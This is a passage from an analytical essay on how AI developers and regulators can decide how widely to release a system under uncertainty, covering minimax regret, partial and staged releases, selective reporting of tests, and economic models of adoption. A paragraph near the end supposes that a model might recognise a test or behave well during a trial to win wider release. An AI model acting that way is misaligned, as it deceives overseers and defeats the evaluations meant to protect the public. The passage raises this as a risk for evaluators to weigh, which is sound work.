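Minimax regret is used to choose a plan before the results arrive, so the plan can lead to a choice that few people would still want after seeing them. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) discusses an example from Stoye (2009). When a trial assigns patients to two treatments by coin toss, the minimax-regret plan is to choose the treatment with the higher number of recoveries minus failures. In the example, 550 of 1,000 patients recover with one treatment and 99 of 100 recover with the other. The differences are 100 and 98, so the planner chooses the treatment with a 55% recovery rate over the one with 99%.

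The plan guards against the hardest case, in which the true recovery rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points with a standard error of about 2, which makes that case very hard to believe. The example is extreme, because a fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in Lim and Park's simulations of trials with 1,000 patients, the plan sometimes rejected a treatment that a conventional test would favour, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 1. Rates of harm from AI systems are often close to 0.

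The problem also arises under partial identification. Suppose a policy's effect in a new population differs by at most 2 from its effect in one study, and by at most 1 from its effect in another. The estimates are 5 and −0.05 respectively, each with a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret plan uses only the closer study, whose estimate is negative, so the policy maker rejects the policy. Yet even if the effect in the other study is at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, the effect in the new population is at least 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04.

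For policy makers who do not have to commit in advance, Lim and Park propose choosing after seeing the results. The policy maker then minimises the largest regret over only the states that remain plausible, such as those in a 95% confidence region. A policy maker who plans this way in advance will never reject the plan's recommendation after seeing the results. Comparing whole plans in advance requires beliefs about how likely each result is, but those beliefs do not affect what to do after a given result. This approach gives up the original guarantee about average regret in every state.

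The table compares these repairs in the main case, where the estimated midpoint is 0.18.

| Standard error | Average regret (cut-off rule) | Mean-square regret | Largest regret over a 95% confidence region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 100% | about 60% | 55% |

Both repairs remove the odd pattern in which a developer with worse data releases the system more widely.

### Which states count as possible

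People can change the minimax-regret choice by adding extreme states to the list, without having to show that those states are likely. A critic who persuades the developer that the filter might fail completely lowers the share released from 62% to 31%. An enthusiast who persuades the developer that release might be worth 3 units per use raises it from 62% to 84%.

Adding good states to the list does not change the decision under the worst-case rule, so enthusiasts have less influence than under minimax regret, while critics have just as much. A Bayesian's decision is harder to change, because an unlikely state has little effect on expected welfare. But a Bayesian gives any state missing from the list a probability of zero, and no test result can raise it.

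Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give an example from economics. Cogley and Sargent modelled the US Federal Reserve as a Bayesian that weighed three theories of the economy, starting in 1959. Economists had not yet developed two of the theories, so nobody could have listed them then. Cogley and Sargent recognised the problem and gave each of the two a starting probability of 1%.

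Dominitz and Manski propose replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a state is possible with a *degree of membership*, m(s), between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. The minimax-regret rule then weights regret in each state by its membership:

min over c of { max over s of m(s) · [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] }

Suppose the developer gives full membership to every state the filter's guarantee allows and lower membership to states where the guarantee fails. The largest regret from release in the failure states is 2.07. If their membership is below about 0.28, their weighted regret is less than 0.57 and they have no effect. If it is above about 0.45, a developer facing an all-or-nothing choice withholds the system.

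The same approach works less well for the worst-case rule. Multiplying welfare by a small number brings it closer to zero, which makes a good state look worse. If every option has positive welfare in every state, a state with a membership of zero becomes the worst state for every option, so they all tie. For a Bayesian, the weights usually change nothing, because dividing them by their total turns them back into ordinary probabilities.

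Dominitz and Manski also allow for a "residual" state for everything nobody has listed. The decision maker gives it a membership and sets limits on how much better one option could be than another in that state. With a membership of 0.1, a developer facing an all-or-nothing choice would still release the system unless withholding it could be better by more than 9.3 units per use in that state. If every use were harmful, release would be worth −9 per use, so only a harm worse than the assumed 10 units could change the decision.

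That calculation depends on the 0.1, and no test can show whether it should be 0.1 or 0.5. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to assign a number to the residual state, and they plan to study whether real decision makers find degrees of membership useful. Until then, Manski's objection to Bayesian priors, that people may have no credible basis for choosing them, also applies to these numbers.

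## Whether a release can be divided

A release to 62% of use keeps the developer's largest regret at 0.35 only if harm shrinks along with the release. For AI systems, this is true of only some kinds of release.

### Balancing two errors

Manski defends a divided release because it limits the loss from both possible errors, releasing a harmful system and withholding a good one. Learning from the first users is a separate reason to start small, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

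The main ethical objection is that a divided release treats similar people differently. Two students may need the same AI tutor, but only one gets it. If the tutor is harmful, only that student suffers. A defender can reply that a lottery gives both students the same chance in advance, and that treating everyone alike risks making the same mistake with everyone. This won't satisfy someone who thinks fairness depends on what people receive.

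The developer could instead hold a single lottery for everybody, with a 62% chance of full release. Everyone would then be in the same position, and the expected regret would still be about 0.35 in the best and worst states. But the developer would lose the benefit of diversifying, because an unlucky draw would produce the full regret of 0.57 or 0.93. Manski's defence therefore supports dividing the release but not holding a lottery.

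The objection is weaker if the developer selects users for a relevant reason, for example by giving a security tool to people who maintain important software. But the range from −0.57 to 0.93 describes average use, and those users are not a random sample, so the range no longer applies to them.

### Dividing by function

The developer in the running example knows far more about some uses than others, so it does better to divide the release by use than by user. Suppose it could offer the system to everyone but block all untested use. Net welfare would be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 per planned use, whatever the harm rate in untested use, so this option dominates withholding the system.

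The developer must still decide how much of the untested 30% to allow. Allowing all of it would add between −1.2 and 0.3 to net welfare. Under the worst-case rule, the developer would block it. A Bayesian who expected a harm rate of 25% there would also block it, because untested use breaks even at a harm rate of 10%. Under minimax regret with fractions, the developer would allow 0.3/(0.3 + 1.2), or 20% of it. The largest possible regret would then be 0.24, and net welfare would be at least 0.39. By comparison, a 62% release of all uses, tested and untested, could lower net welfare to −0.35.

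To divide a release this way, the developer must be able to reliably recognise the uses it wants to block. Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026 with two versions of one model. According to AWS (2026), all customers got Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers (programs that detect risky requests). A small group got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that an older model handles high-risk requests to Fable 5, and that at least 95% of sessions are unaffected.

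Classifiers make mistakes, and people try to get past them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that no company appeared able to resist such attempts perfectly, and that somebody would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually. Some failures are tolerable in the running example. If one in five untested uses got through, net welfare would still be at least 0.39, because the filter limits the harm rate in those uses to 50%.

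Usage caps are another way to divide a release. A limit on the number of requests reduces harms that accumulate, such as bad advice or spam, but does little if a single answer can cause the damage.

A developer that divides a release also needs to be able to enforce the division. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Although the order covered only some users, Anthropic said that it had to disable the models for every customer to ensure compliance. It could at least withdraw them quickly, because customers used them through servers and had no copies.

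### Harm that does not shrink with the release

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model without permission. The developer can't then limit the model to 62% of users or recall it. Theft of the weights has the same effect even if the developer hasn't released the model, so the value of withholding it may not be exactly zero.

Some harms are also too large for the number of users to matter much. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that for most new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The number of victims depends on the target, not on how many people have the attacker's AI model. Manski's basic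 model of treatment choice assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome, and that assumption fails here.

To see how this affects the 62% answer, suppose half of untested use would be harmful. At full release, that harm is 1.5 units per planned use. Now suppose the harm stays at 1.5 units even if the developer releases the system to only 10% of users, while the benefits and the small harm from tested use still grow with the size of the release.

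| Share released | Worst net welfare, proportional harm | Worst net welfare, indivisible harm | Largest regret, proportional harm | Largest regret, indivisible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10% | −0.06 | −1.41 | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 62% | −0.35 | −0.92 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 100% | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With indivisible harm, a 62% release is barely better than withholding. Full release is better than a release to 10% or 62% in both states, because more people benefit and the harm is no greater. Going below 10% would not help much. If harm grew in proportion to the release up to 10%, the best small release would be about 6%, with a largest regret of 0.87. The developer therefore again faces an all-or-nothing choice. It would release in full under minimax regret and would still withhold under the worst-case rule.

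A partial release can sometimes reduce the danger of a single user causing mass harm. Suppose 100 people would use the system for a devastating attack if they had it. A release to a random 10% of users would almost certainly include at least one of them, since the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 38,000. If there were only one such person, the same release would reduce the chance of an attack by 90%. Limiting access at random therefore works best when dangerous users are very rare, though vetting users can help even when they are more common.

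### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also divide a release in time. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study when an AI company should publicly release a model that helps both to repair software and to attack it. In the paper, the company chooses a window of W weekly rounds in which only defenders have the new model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The company can also impose an embargo, which leaves both defenders and attackers with the previous model.

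The two sides then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 rounds. Defenders have to detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine rounds to install. Attackers only have to detect the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. They can also work out an exploit from a shipped patch. In each round that attackers use an exploit, defenders lose 1 unit multiplied by the share of users without the patch.

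The company's payoff is

U = defender welfare − c · (rounds without public access)

Defender welfare is the negative of the damage from attacks, minus 0.05 for each action the defenders take. The penalty for each round of delay, c, is also 0.05.

An attempt's chance of success at each step depends on the AI model in use. Nobody has measured these chances, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from benchmark results and developers' documents while playing the roles of five security experts.

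| Step | Success per round with Claude Opus 4.6 | Success per round with Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Derive an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with success probability p takes 1/p rounds on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, attackers need about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 rounds to detect a flaw and write an exploit. Defenders need about 10.2 rounds to ship a patch, counting the shipping as one round. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers still have Opus 4.6, attackers need about 11.7 rounds, so the patch ships first on average.

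Giving both sides a better model doesn't have this effect. As the shared model advances from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. An embargo doesn't give defenders a lead either.

With two flaws, the company's best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Defender welfare is then 3.48 higher than with an immediate public release, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27. After subtracting 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 for the delay, the company's payoff rises by about 2.3.

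Landolt and colleagues tested how far the result depends on the estimated success rates. For each of four successive model releases, they drew 150 random sets of rates and solved the one-flaw version of the game. A head start for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the release. For Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% of draws, with a median head start of 12 rounds and 23% fewer attacks on average. The result was weakest for the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, where the gain in capability was small. A head start was best in 80% of those draws, and attacks fell by 14%.

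These draws varied only the success rates. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they picked a value from the range that made a limited window best in a made-up test case. For Mythos Preview, some head start remained best at every cost they examined, but its length varied, and it doubled from 12 to 24 rounds when they added a second flaw. They say the model identifies a strategy but not a precise duration. The model gives a good reason to let defenders go first, but little reason to choose 168 days over 84.

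### What Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview

Landolt and colleagues present Project Glasswing as a real example of their strategy. Anthropic did give defenders Mythos Preview first, but it did not plan a fixed period of early access. It said in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that it did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

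The programme's early results fit part of the theory. In the game, the speed of writing and testing patches has the greatest effect on defender welfare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that repairs had become the bottleneck. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers had asked for more time.

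On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations and said that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5. That was 63 days after the announcement of Project Glasswing, far fewer than 168, although some partners had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before the announcement.

The 63 days are not a fair test of the game, however, because the public received a version with restricted security functions, while selected customers could use one without the classifiers. If the safeguards worked, defenders kept their lead after the release. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, again dividing the release by user and function. The game has no safeguards, so the company can only decide when each side gets the whole model. Landolt and colleagues mention safeguards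 as a possible extension of the game.

The game also assumes that attackers have no access during the window, but Fortune (2026) reported in April that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its restricted release. The game leaves out rival companies too. As of 2 June, Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and a longer window would be of little use after that.

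### Choosing which tests to report

A regulator deciding how much of a release to allow usually relies on tests the developer chose. Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, studies how far a researcher can steer a decision maker by choosing what to disclose. The researcher may leave things out but may not lie. Rosenthal assumes that the data have no sampling error and that the decision maker considers every state consistent with the disclosure.

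One of his examples concerns a treatment and two equally large groups of patients. Nobody in the first group recovers, with or without the treatment. In the second group, 50% recover without it and 25% with it. Doctors have mostly treated the second group, so 20% of treated patients recovered and only 10% of untreated ones. If the researcher ignores the groups, the recovery rate for the whole population could be as low as 10% with the treatment and 5% without it. Under the worst-case rule, the decision maker then chooses the treatment, even though it doesn't help the first group and harms the second.

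Rosenthal proves that a researcher can steer a worst-case decision maker to any action, whatever the truth, if and only if all actions have the same lowest possible payoff. Treatments that might all fail completely meet this condition. The researcher can do this while hiding very little, and dividing patients between treatments gives no protection.

Under minimax regret, the result depends on whether the decision maker can split people between treatments. For example, two treatments might each cure everybody or nobody. If everyone must get the same treatment, the researcher can choose to disclose nothing. Either treatment could then be useless while the other cures everyone, so both have a maximum regret of 1. Rosenthal assumes the decision maker breaks such ties as the researcher wishes.

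If the decision maker can divide the patients between the two treatments, giving each treatment to half of them limits regret to 0.5. Suppose the researcher's favourite cures nobody and the other treatment cures everybody. An honest disclosure can't rule this out, because it is true, so giving everyone the favourite still has a largest regret of 1, and the decision maker won't do it. The researcher may still be able to influence what share of patients gets each treatment.

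A deployment decision differs from this because withholding has a known value of zero. If a developer disclosed only the filter's guarantee, net welfare could be anywhere between −4 and 1. A regulator using minimax regret and facing an all-or-nothing choice would then withhold the system. The developer does better by reporting some tests and omitting others. Suppose it has also tested a third of the supposedly untested use and found harm in 48% of cases. If the developer discloses that result, the range for net welfare is [−0.55, 0.45]. If it hides the result, the regulator sees the main case.

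| Regulator's rule | Decision if the developer hides the result | Decision if the developer reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Withhold | Withhold |
| Bayesian, expecting 25% harm wherever there are no results | Release in full | Withhold |
| Minimax regret, all-or-nothing | Release in full | Withhold |
| Minimax regret, fractional | Release to 62% | Release to 45% |

If a developer reports honestly but selectively, the range of possible net benefits always includes the true value. So if release would do net harm, the lower end of the range must be below zero, and a regulator who decides by the worst case will block the release no matter what the developer leaves out. A regulator who minimises regret and can allow a partial release will never allow a full one in that case. This second protection disappears if the harm is indivisible, because a partial release is then no safer than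 a full one.

If regulators know that a developer tested some kind of use and reported nothing about it, they should suspect a bad result. Rosenthal shows that this reasoning can fail in his model, because a researcher can choose a disclosure that would serve the researcher equally well in every state the decision maker still considers possible. In practice, a regulator may not know which tests the developer ran.

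Medicine has tried to solve this problem through early registration. Rosenthal notes that a 2007 US law requires researchers to register many clinical trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to declare which outcomes they will measure. A similar register of AI evaluations would let a regulator see which results were missing. It would not cover informal tests that a developer ran before registering, so a regulator would be better protected if it chose some of the tests itself.

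## Waiting, testing further or releasing to learn

The developer in the main case can put off the decision. It can run new kinds of tests, wait for evidence from elsewhere, or release the system to a few users and watch what happens. Each option takes time or money and is worth doing only if the results could change the decision.

### Which tests are worth running

Repeating the existing tests leaves net welfare between −0.57 and 0.93, no matter how many times the developer runs them. Suppose the developer instead builds tests for another 20% of expected use, leaving only 10% untested. If it measures a harm rate of x in that 20%, net welfare lies between 0.43 − 2x and 0.93 − 2x. The range shrinks from 1.5 units to 0.5, whatever x is.

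| | New tests find 2% harm | New tests find 40% harm |
|---|---|---|
| Net welfare | [0.39, 0.89] | [−0.37, 0.13] |
| Worst-case | Release in full | Withhold |
| Bayesian, expecting 25% harm in the remaining 10% | Release in full | Withhold |
| Minimax regret, all-or-nothing | Release in full | Withhold |
| Minimax regret, fractional | Release in full | Release to 26% |

The rules also imply different values for the test. Suppose a Bayesian developer thinks the harm rate in the new 20% is either 2% or 48%, with equal probability, and expects 25% in the rest. Releasing now has an expected net welfare of 0.18. If the developer tests first, it releases after the good result, for an expected 0.64, and withholds after the bad one. The average is 0.32, so the test is worth up to 0.14 per planned use. A developer who was certain that the rate was 25% would also release but would gain nothing from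 the test, because a test's value depends on the spread of the prior as well as its mean.

Under minimax regret, the test is worth having because it lowers the largest possible regret. With fractional release, it falls from 0.35 to at most 0.125, whatever the test finds, and with an all-or-nothing choice, from 0.57 to at most 0.25.

A developer that bases its decisions on the worst case would not pay for the test. In that case, the test shows that the system is harmful and the developer withholds it, as it would have done without the test. The same developer would release the system after a good result if someone else had paid for the test.

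*More Data or Better Data?* (Dominitz and Manski, 2017) studies how to divide a fixed budget between collecting more data and collecting better data. In the running example, better data means new kinds of test. If a thousand such tests found 2% harm, the range would narrow to about 0.5 units, with a margin of error of about 0.02 at each end.

The developer must also choose which untested uses to test. Economists face a similar choice when they run an experiment in a few places to guide policy in many. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) takes a Bayesian approach, using data from South Asia. Policies based on randomly chosen sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, did much worse than policies based on the best sites. By analogy, testers who study only the uses they fear most may learn little about the rest. *Externally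 Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) minimizes worst-case regret instead of using a prior. Regret includes the cost of the experiments, so the calculation also determines how many sites to choose.

### Adjusting the release as evidence arrives

A fractional release can change as the bounds change. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, imagines that a new group of patients needs treatment every year. The average result of the old treatment, A, is known. The average result of a new treatment is known only to lie between L and U, and these bounds move as evidence comes in. Each year the planner applies the minimax-regret formula for a fractional release to the latest bounds, with A in place of zero, and gives the new treatment to a share

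(U − A)/(U − L)

of that year's patients, as long as A lies between the bounds. Manski calls this *adaptive diversification*.

In his example, the outcome is the number of years a patient survives, up to five. Patients on the old treatment survive 3.5 years on average. With the new treatment, 10% of patients die in the first year and another 2% of the original group die in each later year, but the planner learns this only as it happens.

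| Years since the first patients | Possible average survival with the new treatment | Share given the new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 years | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share dips after the first year, even though only half as many patients died with the new treatment as with the old one. Those deaths ruled out the best possible outcomes, but the survivors could still have died soon afterwards.

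Manski proposed a version of this for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which ordinarily either approves a new drug for general sale or rejects it. When he wrote, final-stage trials usually lasted about three years, which was often too short to observe the outcomes patients care about. The FDA therefore relied on *surrogate outcomes*, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks. Larger trials would not fix this, because the missing information is about later years.

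Under Manski's proposal, trials would run longer, and in the meantime the company could sell a limited quantity of the drug under a renewable licence. The FDA would reset the limit as results came in. An expert board would set the bounds on the drug's effectiveness. At the end of the trial, the FDA would approve or reject the drug as it does now. In his slides *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski adds that rejecting a good drug can be a permanent mistake, because people stop using it and no more data arrive. *Adaptive licensing* (2012) describes a broadly similar system of stepwise approval.

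A developer could handle its release the same way, starting at 62% and moving to 100% or 26% after the new tests. But Manski assumes that patients' responses to the treatment don't change from year to year. AI developers update their systems and people find new uses for them, so evidence about last year's version may not narrow the range for this year's as much.

Manski also points out that choosing the best share for each group separately may not minimise the largest regret over all groups together. A planner who looked ahead might treat more people early to learn more, or fewer if a small trial would reveal as much. If the bounds never narrow enough, the rule leads to a permanent partial release, which companies and patients may not accept.

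### Four models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have studied a similar choice for AI as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman (*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2024) conclude that society should adopt a potentially dangerous technology gradually. Gans (*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, 2024) finds that the need to learn about harms often favours faster adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) recommend limited testing on real users, followed by release or withdrawal. Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026) recommend a cap on how fast a company can expand.

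| Model | What produces evidence | Can society reverse a release? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | In some sectors | Adopt gradually, then faster |
| Gans | Use | Yes in one version, no in the other | Release early to learn, but often only partly if the release is irreversible |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Use, especially by the first testers | Yes | Test on a few users if expected harm exceeds the benefit, then release or withdraw |
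| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | Cap the speed of expansion and update the cap |

All four models take a Bayesian approach to the technology itself, using probabilities of harm. They don't show what a regulator should do if it has only bounds on that harm.

### Whether learning requires use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which in the model means that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will happen, given that none has happened yet, and let μ₀ be its starting value. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at rate λ. The odds of one therefore fall with every year t that passes without it:

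μ/(1 − μ) = [μ₀/(1 − μ₀)] · e^(−λt)

A sector should switch to the new technology when

gain from using it now > μ · λ · η · (loss from being unable to switch back)

where η is the probability that the sector cannot return to the old technology after a disaster. As μ falls and the technology improves, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where it could do least damage.

In the numerical example, the starting probability of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

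Faster growth slows adoption here because a more capable technology also does more damage and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay matters little. This holds only when the damage is large. In sectors where damage would be smaller than output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are very uncertain, and the timetable depends heavily on them. If a disaster took 2 years on average to arrive instead of 20, their formula would give full adoption in about 11 or 12 years at the lower growth rate. The case for gradual adoption is therefore much stronger than the case for waiting 40 years.

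The model also assumes that evidence arrives at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and say that society can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning from use. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering in the first period that a technology is harmful equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption. Releasing a harmful technology at 10% of full adoption therefore has a 10% chance of revealing the harm.

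For the main case, suppose net welfare is either −0.57 or 0.93 and the two periods matter equally. The table shows the best release in the first period.

| Probability that the system is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 65% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, full release has an expected net welfare of −0.045 in the first period. It also reveals whether the system is harmful, so the developer can withdraw a bad system and keep a good one. The second period then has an expected net welfare of 0.35 × 0.93 = 0.33, which is much larger than the expected loss in the first.

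If the developer can't withdraw the system, the release in the second period must be at least as large as in the first. A large first release makes the developer more likely to discover any harm, but it leaves more people stuck with the system if it is harmful. At a 50% probability of harm, the developer holds some use back. At 65%, it releases more than it would if it could learn nothing, because it can use the result to decide whether to expand. Irreversibility is therefore a weaker argument for waiting when waiting produces no evidence.

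Neither assumption fits every kind of harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for direct effects, as they do for drugs and building materials, but not for effects that depend on how people adapt. An AI tutor might at first make students harder to assess and discourage them from working, then later give them better personal teaching. A short test could lead a regulator to delay a system that would do no lasting harm. But a regulator would not need to release a system to find out whether it gives out instructions for making explosives.

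### How many users a trial needs

Gans's assumption about detection understates how useful small trials are for detecting common harms. In the running example, the overall harm rate is 0.7% if untested use is harmless and 15.7% if half of it is harmful. A trial covering 10,000 typical uses would easily distinguish these rates, even if full release meant a million uses.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first testers are the most informative. If m people test a system and κ people would be enough to reveal its effects for certain, the chance of learning something useful is

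(m/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1

If α is 0.5, for example, 1% of the necessary testers give a 10% chance of learning something.

Suppose the developer thinks the system has a 70% probability of being harmful, so full release has an expected net welfare of −0.12 in the first period. In Gans's reversible case, full release is still worthwhile because the second period adds 0.28, for a total of 0.16. If a trial on 1% of use would reveal the same information, the expected loss in the first period would be only 0.0012, and the total would be almost 0.28. The choice between full release and a small trial depends on how many users it takes to find the harm.

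Guerreiro and colleagues require a trial only when expected harm exceeds expected benefit. Otherwise they allow immediate full release, since the regulator can still withdraw the system if it turns out badly. They assume that a withdrawn system has no further effects.

That assumption fails if the developer has published the model's weights, and even complete withdrawal doesn't undo a fraud or restore skills people have lost. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may find it impossible to stop using language models even after learning that they harm students. In their formula, halving the chance of being unable to switch back (η) halves the expected loss from adopting now. A hospital that keeps its staff able to work without an AI system can therefore justify adopting it sooner.

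For an irreversible release, Guerreiro and colleagues set the weight of the second period to zero. Testing then has no value, so the regulator allows any system whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. This assumption is too crude for a release that starts small, because early use can still show whether to expand it, as it does in Gans's irreversible case.

### Why limits may work better than taxes

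A developer usually bears only part of the harm its system does, so it has reason to release too early. Economists' standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm done to others. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects a small tax bill and releases systems that the regulator expects to do net harm.

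The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, with an adjustment for the developer's optimism. But it would have to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator sets it from its own beliefs. The regulator then approves or withdraws the system based on the results of the trial. In the model, this achieves the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, but the limit will be wrong if those beliefs are badly wrong.

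Koh and Sanguanmoo study a company that may know more than its regulator. The company learns from expanding its technology and from the passage of time, but it can't reverse an expansion. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and makes that speed the maximum. It updates the limit as it learns more.

They prove that no other policy has a better worst case over everything the company might know and a broad range of preferences it might have. The argument has two parts:

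1. The company might know no more than the regulator. In that case, no policy can do better for society than the regulator's own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more.
2. The limit guarantees at least this much. If the company expands as fast as it may, it follows the regulator's path. If it goes slower, it must have a reason to expect harm. It cares less about harm than society does, so anything that makes it slow down is also a good reason for society to want it slower.

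The second part fails if the company is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. A speed limit can't make such a company release a useful system. The worst case here also covers only the company's knowledge and preferences. The regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is harmful, so two regulators with different priors would set different limits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may expand faster or slower to influence them.

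### What a delay can buy

Waiting can also give people time to make a system safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time. The benefit of a delay then depends on how quickly safety work succeeds.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long safety research would take at a hypothetical AI company, using judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The research must cut the monthly risk from the company's final model by a factor of about 57 to keep it below a set limit. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving of the risk takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. A deadline meant to stop rivals overtaking the company allows 30 months for the whole project.

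If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 34 months, and the company could not meet both the limit and the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive such research is. A developer that proposes to wait should therefore be able to say what work it will do and how it will tell whether the work has succeeded.

### Harms that a trial can miss

If nothing goes wrong in a trial, that is good news only to the extent that a harmful system would have been caught. Let s be the probability that the trial would reveal a harmful system. In Gans's model, a clean trial changes the probability of harm from μ to

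μ(1 − s) / [μ(1 − s) + 1 − μ]

A clean trial lowers the probability from 20% to about 2% if s is 90%, but only to about 19% if s is 5%.

Rare harms make s small. Suppose full release would cause five disasters a year on average and the risk grows in proportion to use. A trial on 1% of use would have about a 5% chance of causing a disaster in its first year, and would need to run for about 60 years for that chance to reach 95%. Expanding the trial would reveal the problem sooner by exposing more people to it. Gans's assumption that detection grows in proportion to use is reasonable here.

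More users don't help when a harm takes time to appear. Manski gives an example of a drug for a chronic disease whose full effects take 20 years to observe. In one version, the planner gives the new drug to 65% of patients at first and to 74% in year 12. It becomes clear only in year 18 that the old treatment is better. The cost is modest, about $2,100 per patient treated, but a large harm that was slow to appear would be much more serious. AI developers are also tempted to use surrogate outcomes, such as whether users of an AI tutor like it, instead of measuring what those users have learned a year later.

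Small trials can also miss effects that appear only when many people use a system. If 1% of students have an AI tutor, researchers can measure how those students do, but they can't see how schools would change if every student had one. Giving a tutor to every student in a few towns would reveal more about this than giving one to the same number of students spread across a country.

Trials have an advantage over pre-release tests when a model might behave differently if it recognises a test. If the developer picks users at random and doesn't tell the model, an ordinary request in the trial looks much like one after full release. But a model could still respond to the date, or to opportunities that only come with wider use, such as access to a bank's computers. Attackers may also hide a weakness they find until it is worth more to exploit. None of the four economic models includes a system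 or a user that behaves well to get a wider release. If one did, s could be close to zero even in a large trial.

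## When the possible loss is catastrophic

The worst result in the main case is a loss of 0.57 per planned use, smaller than the possible gain of 0.93. A system that helped somebody cause a disaster could do far more harm. Here M is the worst possible loss from full release, and the best case is still a gain of 0.93. M would be 93, for example, if half of untested uses were harmful and each harmful use did about 626 units of harm instead of 10.

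### How the rules behave as the worst loss grows

Under minimax regret, a developer who can divide the release chooses a share of 0.93/(0.93 + M).

| Worst loss M | Share released | Largest regret at that share | All-or-nothing choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 62% | 0.35 | Release |
| 9.3 | 9.1% | 0.85 | Withhold |
| 93 | 1.0% | 0.92 | Withhold |
| 930 | 0.1% | 0.93 | Withhold |

Withholding has a largest regret of 0.93 in every row, so a partial release gains the developer less and less as M grows.

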